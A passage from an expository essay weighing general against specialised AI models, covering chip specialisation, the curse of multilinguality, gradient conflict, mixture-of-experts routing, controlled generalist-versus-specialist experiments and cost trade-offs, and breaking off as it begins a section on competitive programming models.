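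A single large language model can answer legal questions, write code and summarise medical research, and it uses matrix multiplication for all of them. This breadth therefore concentrates demand on a narrow kind of hardware, which gives general models an advantage that is easy to overlook when comparing them with specialised ones. A specialised model that relies on other arithmetic gets fewer calculations for the same money, unless its designers adapt it to the available chips.

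Adapting software to special-purpose chips can be worthwhile. In *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators*, Dally, Turakhia and Han describe a chip for piecing together DNA sequences that is up to 15,000 times as fast as a CPU. But they note that most applications need changes before special hardware can speed them up much. Some of the gains therefore come from better algorithms rather than more specialized circuits.

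In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) warned that hardware can also determine which research ideas succeed. An idea wins the "hardware lottery" if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker expected specialised chips to make the problem worse by raising the cost of trying unusual ideas. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies this to the transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models. If chipmakers optimise for transformers, researchers may neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which might prove better in the long run but lack efficient hardware.

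### When the algorithms change

The chipmaker faces the opposite risk, that its product may become obsolete if researchers do move to a new kind of model. The first TPU soon faced this risk. In July 2016, recurrent networks, which process text or speech one step at a time, made up 29% of its workload. Transformers made up none of it, because researchers introduced them only in June 2017, the same month that Jouppi and colleagues presented their paper. Transformers soon replaced recurrent networks in most work with language.

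A chip that could run only recurrent networks would have lost most of its market within a few years. The TPU's design survived because transformers also depend on matrix multiplication. Google's engineers had aimed to make the chip flexible enough for the networks of 2015 and later, not just those of 2013.

Some companies have since designed more specialized chips. In 2024 the start-up Etched announced Sohu, a chip that runs only transformers. Because Sohu doesn't support other kinds of network, its designers could devote more of the silicon to arithmetic. But it could not have run the recurrent and image networks that made up about a third of the first TPU's workload. Before starting the design, the maker of such a chip has to guess whether it will be fast enough, and whether transformers will remain dominant long enough, for it to succeed.

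### How chips differ from AI models

A specialised AI model carries less of this risk, because developers can retrain it cheaply when a better general model appears. A chip's circuits are fixed after manufacture, and a new design costs tens of millions of dollars or more. The makers of Lisp machines could not turn Sun's latest processor into a Lisp processor in a few weeks. Fast-improving generalists may therefore overtake specialists less easily in AI than they did in chips.

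Chips compete on speed, energy and price, and rarely on the quality of the answer. A CPU can run the same neural network as a TPU and get essentially the same result, but it takes longer and uses more electricity. A general AI model, however, might give a worse medical diagnosis than a specialised one no matter how long it runs. The 500-fold gap in video compression therefore shows how much extra energy a general-purpose chip can use, not how much worse a general AI model's answers must be.

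## Multilingual models: when tasks compete inside one network

Multilingual models are a well-studied case of negative transfer, where learning one task makes a model worse at another. They are convenient for studying it because researchers can add languages while keeping the basic task, predicting text, the same.

### The curse of multilinguality

In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) trained models to fill in missing words in text from up to 100 languages. They tested the models on XNLI, a benchmark in which a model must judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

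As the number of languages rose from 7 to 15, accuracy improved, especially in languages with little text, such as Swahili and Urdu. Beyond 15, it fell in every language. For models of the same size, average accuracy was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100. Conneau and colleagues called this the "curse of multilinguality".

Adding languages hurt larger models less. A 30-language model matched the original 7-language one when the researchers made its network 25% wider, but a 100-language model still lagged when they made it 50% wider. They attributed this to its vocabulary, the fixed list of word pieces a model uses to represent text. All the models had 150,000 pieces, so 100 languages had to share the same number of pieces as 7. In a separate test, increasing the vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 pieces raised accuracy by 2.8 points, even though the researchers shrank the rest of the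 network to keep the total number of parameters constant.

They also compared one 7-language model with seven single-language models. All used the same basic network, but the shared model had a larger vocabulary.

| Model | English | Swahili | Urdu | Average of 7 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven single-language models | 86.7% | 70.8% | 65.1% | 77.5% |
| One shared model, taught the test task in English only | 85.7% | 71.2% | 66.9% | 76.2% |
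| One shared model, taught the test task in all languages | 87.2% | 75.7% | 71.5% | 80.0% |

The shared model did worse on average than the single-language models when it learned the test task from English examples alone. It did better than they did, even in English, after also learning from translations of those examples. A single-language model can't use examples in other languages, so this is an advantage of breadth, although the translations also gave the shared model more training.

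The final 100-language model, XLM-R, had 550 million parameters. It averaged 91.8 on a set of English tests, compared with 92.8 for RoBERTa, a strong English-only model of the time.

The curse of multilinguality also affects models that read text as images and have no vocabulary, so dividing up the vocabulary can't be its only cause. In *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026), adding languages lowered scores on all five benchmarks, even though each original language kept the same amount of data and compute. A larger model trained on all the languages beat the smaller models trained on fewer, including one trained only on English. An English-only model of the larger size might have done even better.

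### Conflicting gradients

Languages can interfere with each other in several ways, which call for different remedies. One is that they require opposite changes to the same parameters. At each training step, an algorithm calculates a gradient for each task, which shows how to change the parameters to reduce that task's errors fastest.

Suppose a network has only two parameters. To improve at French, it should change them by (3, 1), which means raising the first by three small units and the second by one. To improve at Finnish, it should change them by (−3, 1). The cosine of the angle between these two changes measures how far they agree:

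cosine = (3 × (−3) + 1 × 1) / (√10 × √10) = −0.8.

A cosine of 1 means the two updates point the same way, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite. Because these two updates are equally long, a cosine of −0.8 means the Finnish update undoes about 80% of what the French update did for French, as long as the steps are small. The two updates sum to (0, 2), so the first parameter ends where it started.

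### Limited capacity and shared neurons

Adding languages can also exhaust a model's capacity, even when the languages don't conflict with one another. *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026) explains that languages share many parameters, but each also needs some of its own. Small models are therefore affected most.

A network's capacity is hard to estimate because its features can share neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a noun is plural. In superposition, the network represents each feature as a pattern of activity across several neurons, rather than using one neuron per feature, and each neuron takes part in many patterns.

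For example, two neurons can represent three features if the patterns point 120° apart, like the blades of a wind turbine. When one feature is active at strength 1, its reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5. The network can remove this error by setting negative readings to zero. But when two features are active together at strength 1, each reading falls to 0.5. Sharing therefore works best for features that rarely occur together. Features specific to Finnish and to Swahili should share neurons well, because few texts contain both languages.

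The number of patterns that barely interfere with one another can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves a related result, that the space in which a model represents text has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages to keep the quality of its representations. Going from 100 languages to 1,000 would then take no more extra space than going from 10 to 100.

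The same paper nevertheless found the curse in trained models, and its severity varied with the data, the compute and the method of evaluation. The theorem shows that a good arrangement exists, but training may not produce it. The theorem also doesn't cover the parameters a model needs to learn each language's words and grammar.

### Unequal shares of training data

A model may also be bad at a language because it was trained on little text in that language. XLM-R's training data contained about 390 times as much English as Welsh. To reduce this imbalance, Conneau and colleagues sampled each language in proportion to its share of the data raised to the power of 0.3. Since 390^0.3 is about 6, they sampled English about 6 times as often as Welsh. Higher powers helped English and French but hurt Swahili and Urdu.

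In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) tried to separate this effect from interference. They first fixed the total training data at 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text) and varied the share that was English. Performance in the other languages fell once English made up more than about 40%. They then fixed the non-English data at 90 billion tokens and added English on top. Performance in the other languages hardly fell, even when English made up 60% of the total, so the earlier decline came from the loss of non-English data rather than the presence of English.

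Next, Foroutan and colleagues increased the number of other languages from 25 to 400 in a model with 3 billion parameters, while keeping English at 40 billion tokens. They measured the model's loss, a score for its errors in predicting text. When the other languages appeared in their natural proportions, the loss on English stayed at 2.678. When they boosted rare languages, the same increase in languages raised it from 2.675 to 2.707. They attribute such increases in loss to the model's limited capacity and the poor quality of much of the text in rare languages.

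This result is less surprising given that the rarest languages, in natural proportions, supply very little of the text, so including hundreds of them adds little to what the model must learn. Still, it shows that the number of languages is a poor guide to how much they will interfere with one another.

*Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation* (2022) similarly found that, in translation models, the number of other languages and their similarity to the language in question had little effect on interference. Model size, the amount of data in that language and its share of the total data mattered much more.

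### How much larger must a multilingual model be?

The best estimates of the cost of adding languages come from Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, who analysed 774 training runs with models of up to 8 billion parameters. For models that see equal amounts of each language, they fitted this formula to the loss on a single language:

loss = *L* + *A* × *K*^0.11 / *N*^*a* + *B* × *K*^(−0.04) / *D*^*b*.

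*K* is the number of languages, *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the amount of data in the language being tested. The other letters are constants, including *L*, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Adding languages increases the term with *N*, which is the loss from limited capacity. It also reduces the term with *D*, which is the loss from limited data, because the model can apply some of what it learns in one language to another.

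In a later summary, also called *ATLAS*, Longpre and Ebrahimi (2026) describe how to double the number of languages a model covers using the least compute, without making it worse at any of them. The table adds the original paper's figures for quadrupling the number of languages.

| Increase in languages | Model size | Total data | Data per language | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.18 times | 1.66 times | 83% | 1.96 times |
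| 4 times | 1.4 times | 2.74 times | 68% | 3.8 times |

The training compute a shared model needs to match single-language models rises almost as fast as the number of languages. If the formula holds from 1 language to 50, a 50-language model needs about 44 times the compute of one single-language model to match that performance in every language, while fifty separate models need 50 times. The shared model therefore performs much worse than the specialists when trained with the compute of one of them, and only slightly better when trained with the compute of all fifty.

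In the simple budget formula from the first section, this would mean that languages share almost nothing, but they share a fair amount, since each needs less data as others join. The shared model must also be larger, however, so training on each token takes more computation, which offsets most of the saving in data. That saving matters more for languages like Welsh, where text may be scarcer than computing power.

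The 50-language model would be only about 2.5 times as large as a single-language model, so a company would store far fewer parameters than with 50 separate models. But each answer would take more computation than one from a specialist.

Longpre and colleagues also found some support for specialists. They compared single-language models with 2 billion parameters that were trained either from scratch or from a model already trained on many languages. The multilingual start gave better results at first, but training from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The researchers had no clear explanation.

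### Which languages help each other

Longpre and colleagues measured how much one language helps another by training models on equal amounts of two languages. They counted the tokens each model needed to match a model trained on 42 billion tokens of the first language alone. If a two-language model needs 84 billion tokens, the second language made no difference, because half of those tokens are in the first. The second language helped if the model needs fewer tokens and interfered if it needs more.

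The researchers tested 80 language pairs this way and estimated the results for the rest. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, French for 16, and Spanish for 13. Norwegian gained most from Swedish and German, Malay from Indonesian, and Arabic from Hebrew.

Languages with the same script helped each other more than those with different scripts, perhaps because they share word pieces. But the average score was negative even for pairs with the same script, so a typical second language interfered slightly at this model size. The help was also often one-sided. French and Spanish benefited each other about equally, but among less closely related languages, help in one direction was a poor predictor of help in the other.

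Foroutan and colleagues found that relatedness between languages mattered less. When they trained models on Slavic languages, adding English helped about as much as adding Russian, as long as the added language made up no more than half the data. Beyond that, Russian was slightly better. Combining English and Russian worked best.

### Capacity or conflict?

In *MoEMB*, Cui, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tried to find out whether limited capacity or conflicting gradients makes generalists worse. They studied embedding models, which turn text, images and video into lists of numbers so that a search engine can match a query with similar items.

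They used three base models. Two were dense, meaning they use all their parameters on every input. The third was a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each piece of input. This model had 35 billion parameters but used only about 3 billion at a time.

From each base model, the researchers trained one specialist for image classification, another for image retrieval and a generalist on the full mixture of tasks.

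| Base model | Task group | Specialist's score | Generalist's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 2 billion parameters | Classification | 60.69 | 56.53 | 4.16 |
| Dense, 2 billion parameters | Retrieval | 73.06 | 71.17 | 1.89 |
| Dense, 9 billion parameters | Classification | 63.50 | 61.34 | 2.16 |
| Dense, 9 billion parameters | Retrieval | 77.49 | 75.81 | 1.68 |
| Mixture of experts, 35 billion parameters | Classification | 59.73 | 58.97 | 0.76 |
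| Mixture of experts, 35 billion parameters | Retrieval | 74.04 | 72.54 | 1.50 |

The generalist scored lower than a specialist of the same size every time, but the average gap fell from 3.0 points to 1.9 and then 1.1. The 9-billion-parameter generalist also beat both 2-billion-parameter specialists.

Cui and colleagues then measured conflict between ten task categories. Their score is the cosine between two gradients with its sign reversed, or zero if the gradients agree, so the French and Finnish updates above would score 0.8. The average score was 0.020 and the highest was 0.112. The researchers concluded that the generalists suffered mainly from a lack of capacity.

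That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The researchers measured gradients separately at the model's output and in the router, but not in the rest of the shared parameters. Even when two tasks require unrelated changes to their outputs, their updates can move the same shared parameter in opposite directions.

The shrinking gap isn't conclusive either, because a larger model can also reduce conflict between tasks by using different parameters for each. The gap also shrank unevenly. For retrieval it fell only from 1.89 to 1.50, although the largest model had about 17 times as many parameters as the smallest. The largest model's specialists also did worse than the 9-billion-parameter ones, so it was not simply a better version of the others.

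The most informative comparison is between the smallest and largest base models, which use similar numbers of parameters on each input. The specialists averaged 66.9 with both, while the generalists improved from 63.9 to 65.8. The extra parameters helped only the generalists, as one would expect if learning many tasks had left them short of capacity. The two base models differ in other ways too, so this evidence is only suggestive.

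### Gradient surgery

If conflicting gradients are the problem, one remedy is to edit them. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) introduced PCGrad, which calculates a gradient for each task and compares the gradients in pairs. When two conflict, it removes the part of each that opposes the other.

In the earlier example, PCGrad changes the French update from (3, 1) to (0.6, 1.8), which no longer harms Finnish, and the Finnish update from (−3, 1) to (−0.6, 1.8). Together they add up to (0, 3.6). Without PCGrad they add up to (0, 2), which points in the same direction, so taking a step 1.8 times as large would have had the same effect.

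*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022) proves a more general version of this. At each step, PCGrad is equivalent to changing the weight on each task. With two tasks, PCGrad also stops wherever their gradients point in exactly opposite directions, even if one is much larger. If one task's update is (3, 0) and the other's is (−1, 0), ordinary training continues because the first task gains more than the second loses, but PCGrad cancels both updates.

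The paper also found that ordinary training, which adds up the errors on all tasks, matched or beat PCGrad and similar methods when researchers tuned it well. This suggests that conflict between individual updates is seldom the main obstacle, or at least that editing the updates seldom removes it. If two languages need different values of the same parameter, no update can satisfy both.

Changing the order in which a model learns languages doesn't seem to help either. When Foroutan and colleagues introduced languages in stages, the languages other than English ended up with about the same loss as when the model learned all of them from the start. English improved, but only because the model saw more of it.

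### Does routing concede the specialists' point?

Adding parameters works more reliably, and a mixture of experts limits the extra computation by using only some of them for each token. The main model in MoEMB has 256 experts in each layer and uses 8 of them, plus one that is always active, for each token. It scored 70.4 on a benchmark of 78 tasks, compared with 63.6 for a dense model with 2 billion parameters. But when Cui and colleagues split a dense model into experts, the resulting model scored only 63.1. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from the larger model's earlier training, in which the experts and router learned together.

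Goldfeder and colleagues treat such routing as a concession to specialisation. They are right that a network is often more efficient when it uses only some of its parameters for each task.

However, the experts in these models are not much like specialised systems. Cui and colleagues found that the router's choices depended mainly on whether the input was a photo, a video, a document or text, and much less on the task. No expert in the model does retrieval or classification by itself. Giving the router information about the task lowered the overall score from 70.3 to 69.6, and training it to send conflicting tasks to different experts raised the score by only 0.3 points.

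A better example for the critics is *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models* (2024), which trains separate models on different groups of languages, so its experts really are specialists. According to *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Misalignment* (2026), these models outperformed jointly trained ones across 16 languages. But a set of models has more parameters than any one model in it, so extra capacity may explain part of the gain.

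Even so, a company could sell the separate models as a single system, which would compete as one AI, like the AI with a protein module in the first section. Relying on routing therefore means accepting that uniform networks are inefficient, but not that a broad system must lose to a narrow one.

The broad system does need more memory, because it has to store all its experts even though it uses only a few at a time. But it may need less extra memory than this suggests. When Cui and colleagues permanently removed half the experts from their model, its average score across all 78 tasks fell by only 0.8 points.

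## One model against several specialists at equal computing cost

Most published comparisons of general and specialised AI models are weak evidence on whether breadth harms performance, because the models had different resources. When a general model wins, it has usually had far more data and computing, while a winning specialist may have had data that the general model never saw. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025), a benchmark of models that interpret medical images, suggests building clinical AI agents on general models with hundreds of billions of parameters or more instead of on small medical ones. Even in one of its closer pairings, the medical model is larger than the general one. Such results can still help a hospital choose a product.

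A controlled comparison gives both sides the same design and the same total training. The only difference is whether one model learns the tasks together or several models learn them separately. In an early example from 2023, Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues fitted formulas to models trained on pairs of data types, such as speech and text. In small models, learning one type interfered with learning the other, but in larger models it could help. The controlled comparisons of 2026 cover more practical tasks, and their results disagree.

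### Three agent skills in one model

One of the most closely matched comparisons comes from *MACO-RL*, by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026). They trained copies of Qwen3.5-27B, a language model with 27 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts tasks repeatedly, and each update makes its successful attempts more likely. One copy learned to fix software bugs, another to do jobs through a computer's command line, and a third to do office work with email, calendars and documents. A fourth learned all three kinds of task.

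| | Three specialists combined | One joint model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1.821 billion | 1.852 billion |
| Compute hours | 13,091 | 12,572 |
| Average score on three benchmarks | 64.28% | 68.41% |

The joint model used about as much compute as the three specialists combined, so each specialist used about a third as much on average. The token counts include the text the models generated during training, but not the instructions and tool outputs they were given. Both totals include the same 1.001 billion tokens and 3,993 hours used beforehand to sort the tasks by difficulty. This shared amount makes the totals look more alike, but even without it, the joint model used only about 4% more tokens and 6% fewer hours than the specialists combined.

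Neither total includes the compute used to train the base model, which all four copies started from. The specialists were therefore narrow only in their post-training, so the experiment can't show how well a model trained only on office work would have done.

Zhang and colleagues tested the models repeatedly during training. They took the joint model's three scores from the point when their average was highest, but took each specialist's score from its own best point. This favours the specialists, because a joint model may peak at different times on different tasks. The joint model still did better, although some of its lead could be chance. The command-line benchmark has only 89 tasks, and the researchers give no confidence interval for the difference.

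They also compared the joint model with an office specialist after both had trained on the same number of office tasks. The joint model peaked at 80.3% on an office benchmark and the specialist at 76.5%. The joint model had used more computing in total because it had also trained on the other two tasks, but if those tasks had caused negative transfer, it should have scored lower than the specialist.

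Joint training can still fail if the tasks are combined badly. In a later stage with four tasks, Zhang and colleagues compared updates that used all four tasks at once with updates that used one task at a time, in rotation. With rotation, the model began to misuse its tools, and its reward for office work fell to zero by the 25th step. The researchers suspect this happened because each update uses attempts made by a slightly older version of the model. After three updates on other tasks, the model may have changed too much to learn safely from its old attempts at office work. Someone who had tried only rotation could have concluded that the tasks were incompatible.

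### When separate training worked better

In *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures*, Hauzenberger, Schmidinger and colleagues (2026) found an advantage for separate training. They replaced part of a language model with a design that needs less computation on long texts, then compared two ways of training the altered model to imitate the original. In the first, they trained four specialists, in mathematics, science, code and chat, on about 5 billion tokens each and averaged their parameters to make a single model. In the second, they trained one model on 20 billion tokens of all four subjects.

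| Benchmark | Llama, merged | Llama, joint | Qwen, merged | Qwen, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 54% | 37% | 65% | 63% |
| Code (HumanEval) | 63% | 50% | 78% | 76% |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 21% | 16% | 26% | 19% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69% | 49% | 67% | 62% |
| Average of 13 benchmarks | 48% | 41% | 58% | 54% |

The merged model is also a generalist, the same size as the joint model, and takes the same amount of computing to run. The experiment therefore compares two ways of making a generalist, and doesn't show that four specialists beat one generalist. The merged models did worse at science than the science specialists they came from, which suggests that averaging also caused some interference.

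Hauzenberger and colleagues attribute the result to the joint model having fewer updates on the specialised examples that matter for the benchmarks. Their data tables make this doubtful for Qwen. The joint model's training mixture combined the four Qwen specialists' mixtures in equal parts, so each subject received about 5 billion tokens either way. The Llama specialists trained on different mixtures from the joint model, and the merged model's lead was nearly twice as large as with Qwen. Some of the Llama result may therefore come from better data.

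The merged model also had a tuning advantage. The researchers chose each specialist's weight partly by testing combinations on small sets of benchmark tasks, while the joint model's subjects had fixed, equal shares. Averaging may also help by itself, since other researchers have found that averaging several versions of a model can improve it even when all of them learned the same task. Training four copies on 5 billion tokens of the full mixture each and then merging them would test this. If the result did as well as the merged specialists, specialisation would not be the reason for the gain.

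The two experiments differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why joint training did well in one and badly in the other. Fixing software, using a command line and doing office work all require a model to plan, use tools and recover from errors, so training on one may have helped with the others. Mathematics and chat probably share less. The joint model in MACO-RL was also three to four times as large, so its tasks had less need to share the same parameters, and it learned from its own attempts instead of from fixed texts.

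### Robots that handle several objects

Two robotics experiments from September 2026 are more alike, and they disagree too. Both gave the generalist the combined budget of the specialists.

In *Weave* (2026), robots learned to handle nine objects, guided by examples of people handling them. Each of nine specialists trained on one object for 3,000 rounds, and a generalist trained on all nine for 27,000. The generalist succeeded as often as the specialists on three objects and more often on the other six. *Weave* attributes this to the generalist having to learn how an object's shape determines the right grip, while a specialist can memorise one grip. The specialists copied the human movements more closely, but the generalist moved more conservatively, which left more room to recover from mistakes. Breadth therefore lowered peak performance only when measured by accuracy of imitation.

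*UniDex-ViTac* (2026) trained ten specialists for 1,000 updates each and a joint model for 10,000, with the same network design and the same information about the objects. The specialists succeeded about 94% of the time in the final tests, while the joint model had reached only 56% when its training ended. Success was measured slightly differently in the two cases, but the gap is far too large for that to explain it. A second generalist, which learned from the specialists' successful attempts, reached 68%. That figure is a poor measure of how much breadth reduces performance, because this generalist relied on the kind of sensors a real robot would have, while the specialists had exact information that a real robot would lack.

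Joint training may have failed in UniDex-ViTac because the joint model lacked capacity, since it had one network while the specialists had ten between them. It also used the specialists' training settings, which may not suit a model that learns ten objects at once. Neither the budget nor the number of objects can explain why joint training failed in this experiment and worked in the other.

The answer can also depend on which resource is held equal. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) trained robots on 16 tasks. With the same data-collection budget, the single-task experts did slightly better on average than the generalists. But training one generalist on all the tasks took about a third as many steps as training 16 experts separately, for similar gains. A laboratory short of computing power might therefore prefer the generalist, while one that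 cares only about the best result on each task might prefer the experts.

### Splitting one model into sixteen

All the specialists so far, apart from the robots in the September experiments, started from a broad base model. Seto, Ablin and colleagues asked how much of that broad training a set of specialists needs in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026). They sorted web pages into 16 subjects and compared three ways of training on the same total number of tokens: training one model on everything, training 16 specialists from scratch, and training one model for a while before making 16 copies that each continued on its own subject. A router sent each question to the copy for the closest subject.

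With models of 1.3 billion parameters, specialists trained from scratch did much worse than the single model. Each had only a sixteenth of the tokens and had to learn English separately. Specialists that started as copies of one partly trained model did best, beating the single model by 1.5% to 2% on question-answering benchmarks. In the longest runs, the researchers used 340 billion of the 720 billion tokens for shared training, which left about 24 billion for each copy.

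The best time to split depends on how much the subjects share. Suppose 16 million training tokens remain. The researchers can use them all for shared training, which helps every subject a little, or train each of 16 copies on 1 million tokens of its own subject. Splitting is worthwhile once a copy learns more from 1 million tokens of its own subject than from 16 million general ones. Larger models reach this point later, probably because they take longer to run out of capacity.

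Seto and colleagues showed that capacity matters by training a tiny network to memorise two phone books of 80,000 entries each. When the books were identical, more shared training was always better. When they had half their entries or none in common, accuracy peaked when shared training took up 20% to 40% of the budget and fell towards zero beyond that, because the network was too small to hold both books. With a larger total budget, two specialists trained from the start each memorised their own book perfectly.

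Their formula for a model's loss on one subject includes a term for this effect:

*E* / [(1 + (*N*/*N*₀)^*a*) × (1 + (*D*/*D*₀)^*b*)].

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training on that subject alone, and the other letters are positive constants. If a model never specialises, *D* is zero and the term depends only on the model's size, so a larger model can reduce it but additional general training can't. The researchers built this assumption into the formula, which is therefore not independent evidence for it. However, after they had fitted the formula to smaller models, it predicted the results of models with 2.7 billion parameters well.

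### When a generalist must match every specialist

The opposite extreme is a generalist that has lost no performance by sharing its capacity across tasks. As the first section explained, *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* proves that no specialist can beat a generalist on any task in an even mixture, provided the generalist has no excess error on that mixture.

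Excess error arises when a model treats two situations as the same although they require different predictions. Suppose the next word in a text is always "metres" if the writer is British and "feet" if the writer is American, but the model can't tell which the writer is. If both are equally common, the model does best by giving each word a probability of one half, and its excess error is one bit each time. A model has no excess error only if it distinguishes every pair of situations that require different predictions in any of its tasks. Such a model makes all the distinctions that each specialist needs.

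A small network may not have room for all these distinctions. The paper proves that if every model of a given type must merge at least one pair that matters, every such model has some excess. A specialist of the same size can ignore distinctions that its own task doesn't require and may have room for all the rest. In the phone book example, either book fits in the network by itself, so a specialist can be perfect at its own book, but no generalist of that size can be perfect at both.

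The guarantee also weakens quickly when the excess is small but not zero. If a model's excess averages 0.01 over ten equally common tasks, the excess could be 0.1 on one task and zero on the other nine, and a specialist could beat the model on that one task.

### Training budget, model size and cost per answer

When a generalist has the combined training budget of the specialists, it can outperform them on their own tasks, as it did in MACO-RL and Weave. UniDex-ViTac shows that it can also do much worse. A generalist seems most likely to win when the tasks share skills and the model has capacity to spare, but no experiment here varied either factor alone.

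There is less evidence about a generalist with the budget of only one specialist. *Accordion* (2026) trained a language model that can run at three depths, so users can choose between less computation and more thorough processing. Trained on 80 billion tokens in total, it performed nearly as well as three separate models trained on 80 billion each. However, the three "tasks" were the same text prediction at different depths, so they shared nearly everything. MACO-RL did not test this case, and a specialist with the joint model's entire budget might have caught up with it.

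A comparison at equal model size gives the specialists more parameters in total, because each one is as large as the generalist. In language pretraining, this comparison favours specialists most clearly. For every model size they tested, Seto and colleagues found a training budget beyond which the specialists always beat the single model. At large budgets, a single model needed up to 50 times as much data to match them, because a model near its capacity gains little from more text. Same-sized specialists also did better among the embedding models in the previous section, though the gap was smaller in larger models. MACO-RL is an exception, because its generalist won even though all its models had 27 billion parameters.

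Giving a generalist more parameters makes each answer take more computation, unless the model uses only some of them at a time. Seto and colleagues compared specialist copies of different sizes with a single 6.7-billion-parameter model that had the same training compute. The 1.3-billion-parameter copies did worse than the large model, but the 2.7-billion-parameter copies did 0.6% better with about 40% of the computation per token. Storing all 16 copies takes more memory, because together they have 43 billion parameters. Keeping only the copies most relevant to the benchmarks saved memory but lowered accuracy by about 1%.

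*Multimodality as Supervision* (2026) found a similar advantage in computer vision. It tested small models trained on images and other sensor data from the particular place where they would be used. These could outperform general models that were trained on internet data and needed four times as much computation to run. The result shows that a specialist can give better answers with less computation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of breadth, because the small models also had data from the right place.

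Each new place needs its own specialist, however, and training it costs money. If training costs *C*, a specialist's answer costs *s* and a generalist's answer costs *g*, the specialist becomes cheaper overall after

*C* / (*g* − *s*) answers.

If training a specialist takes as much computation as a million of its answers, and the generalist uses four times as much per answer, the specialist uses less computation in total after about 333,000 answers. Better training methods can lower this number by making a smaller specialist good enough. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports that mixing a small share of specialised text into pretraining, before the usual final training on that text, helped more than adding general text or parameters.

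A company that answers millions of similar questions may therefore have good reason to build a specialist even if a general model answers them equally well. For a task that comes up only a few thousand times, the general model would be cheaper in this example, even though each answer costs four times as much.

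## Finance, programming and mathematics: general models overtake specialised ones

Around 2020 it was reasonable to expect specialised AI systems to stay ahead of general ones. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours that specialised systems "often outperform general ones". He said researchers seemed to find it easier to build a separate program for each Atari game than one program that played them all well. The podcast released the interview in 2020, but Garfinkel wrote in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* that they had recorded it about a year earlier, before GPT-3 existed.

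GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020, could attempt a new language task after reading a few examples in its prompt. One listener suggested testing Garfinkel's expectation by comparing the cost of producing GPT-3 with the combined cost of the specialised systems that held the records on the same tasks. That comparison would have been fair only if GPT-3 did the tasks equally well, and its results were mixed. It correctly guessed the last word of a passage 86% of the time, compared with a previous record of 68%. But on SuperGLUE, a set of tests of language understanding, it scored 72, while the best specially trained system scored 89.

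Garfinkel replied that a shortage of data could favour generality. If a trillion Shakespearean sonnets existed, training on them alone would probably be the best way to build a model that writes sonnets. Nobody has that many, so the model has to learn from other English text first.

### Finance and medicine

Bloomberg, the financial data company, had far more specialised text than most firms. In March 2023 it announced BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters. The company had assembled a training set of 363 billion tokens of financial text, much of it from archives built up over 40 years, and 345 billion tokens of general text. On financial tasks the model beat openly available general models, including one more than three times its size.

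OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier. Later that year, Xianzhi Li and colleagues ran it on several of the same tests. GPT-4 correctly answered 76% of questions about the figures in company reports, compared with 43% for BloombergGPT. BloombergGPT was slightly better at identifying the names of people, companies and places in financial agreements, but a much simpler model trained only for that task outperformed both.

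Bloomberg used about 2.4 × 10²³ operations to train BloombergGPT, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, roughly 80 times as many. With that much computing, OpenAI could have trained a model like BloombergGPT for each of about 80 professions. The result shows which model a bank should have preferred in 2023, but it can't show that breadth made GPT-4 better at finance, because GPT-4 was also trained with far more computing.

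Medicine followed a similar course. Google gave a general model extra medical training to make Med-PaLM 2, which in May 2023 correctly answered 86.5% of the questions in MedQA, a test in the style of US medical licensing exams. Six months later, Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft got 90.2% from GPT-4 without any further training. Their prompt showed the model similar questions with worked answers and had it reason step by step. They ran each question several times with the answer options shuffled and took the most common choice. However, the two systems had different base models, so the gap between their scores doesn't show the effect of medical training alone.

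In 2024, Daniel Jeong and colleagues isolated the effect of medical training by comparing seven medical language models with the general models they were built from. A prompt that suits one model may not suit another, so they searched for the best prompt for each. On medical questions, the medical model was significantly better in 12% of the comparisons, significantly worse in 38% and tied in the rest.

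More thorough medical training can produce better results. In 2025 Google reported that MedGemma, a medical version of its Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, answered about 88% of MedQA questions correctly, compared with about 75% for the original. MedGemma scored within three points of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger general model, at roughly a tenth of the computing cost per answer. A hospital that wants a small, cheap model therefore has reason to choose a specialist, even if a generalist scores highest.

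### Hand-made strategies at the informatics olympiad

The finance and medicine results compare models from different companies, so the models differ in many ways at once. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (El-Kishky, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes a closer comparison, between three OpenAI models from one family. The first, o1, is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The second, o1-ioi, is a version of o1 that OpenAI specialised in 2024 for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The third, which OpenAI had a few months later, is an early version of o3, the general successor to o1.

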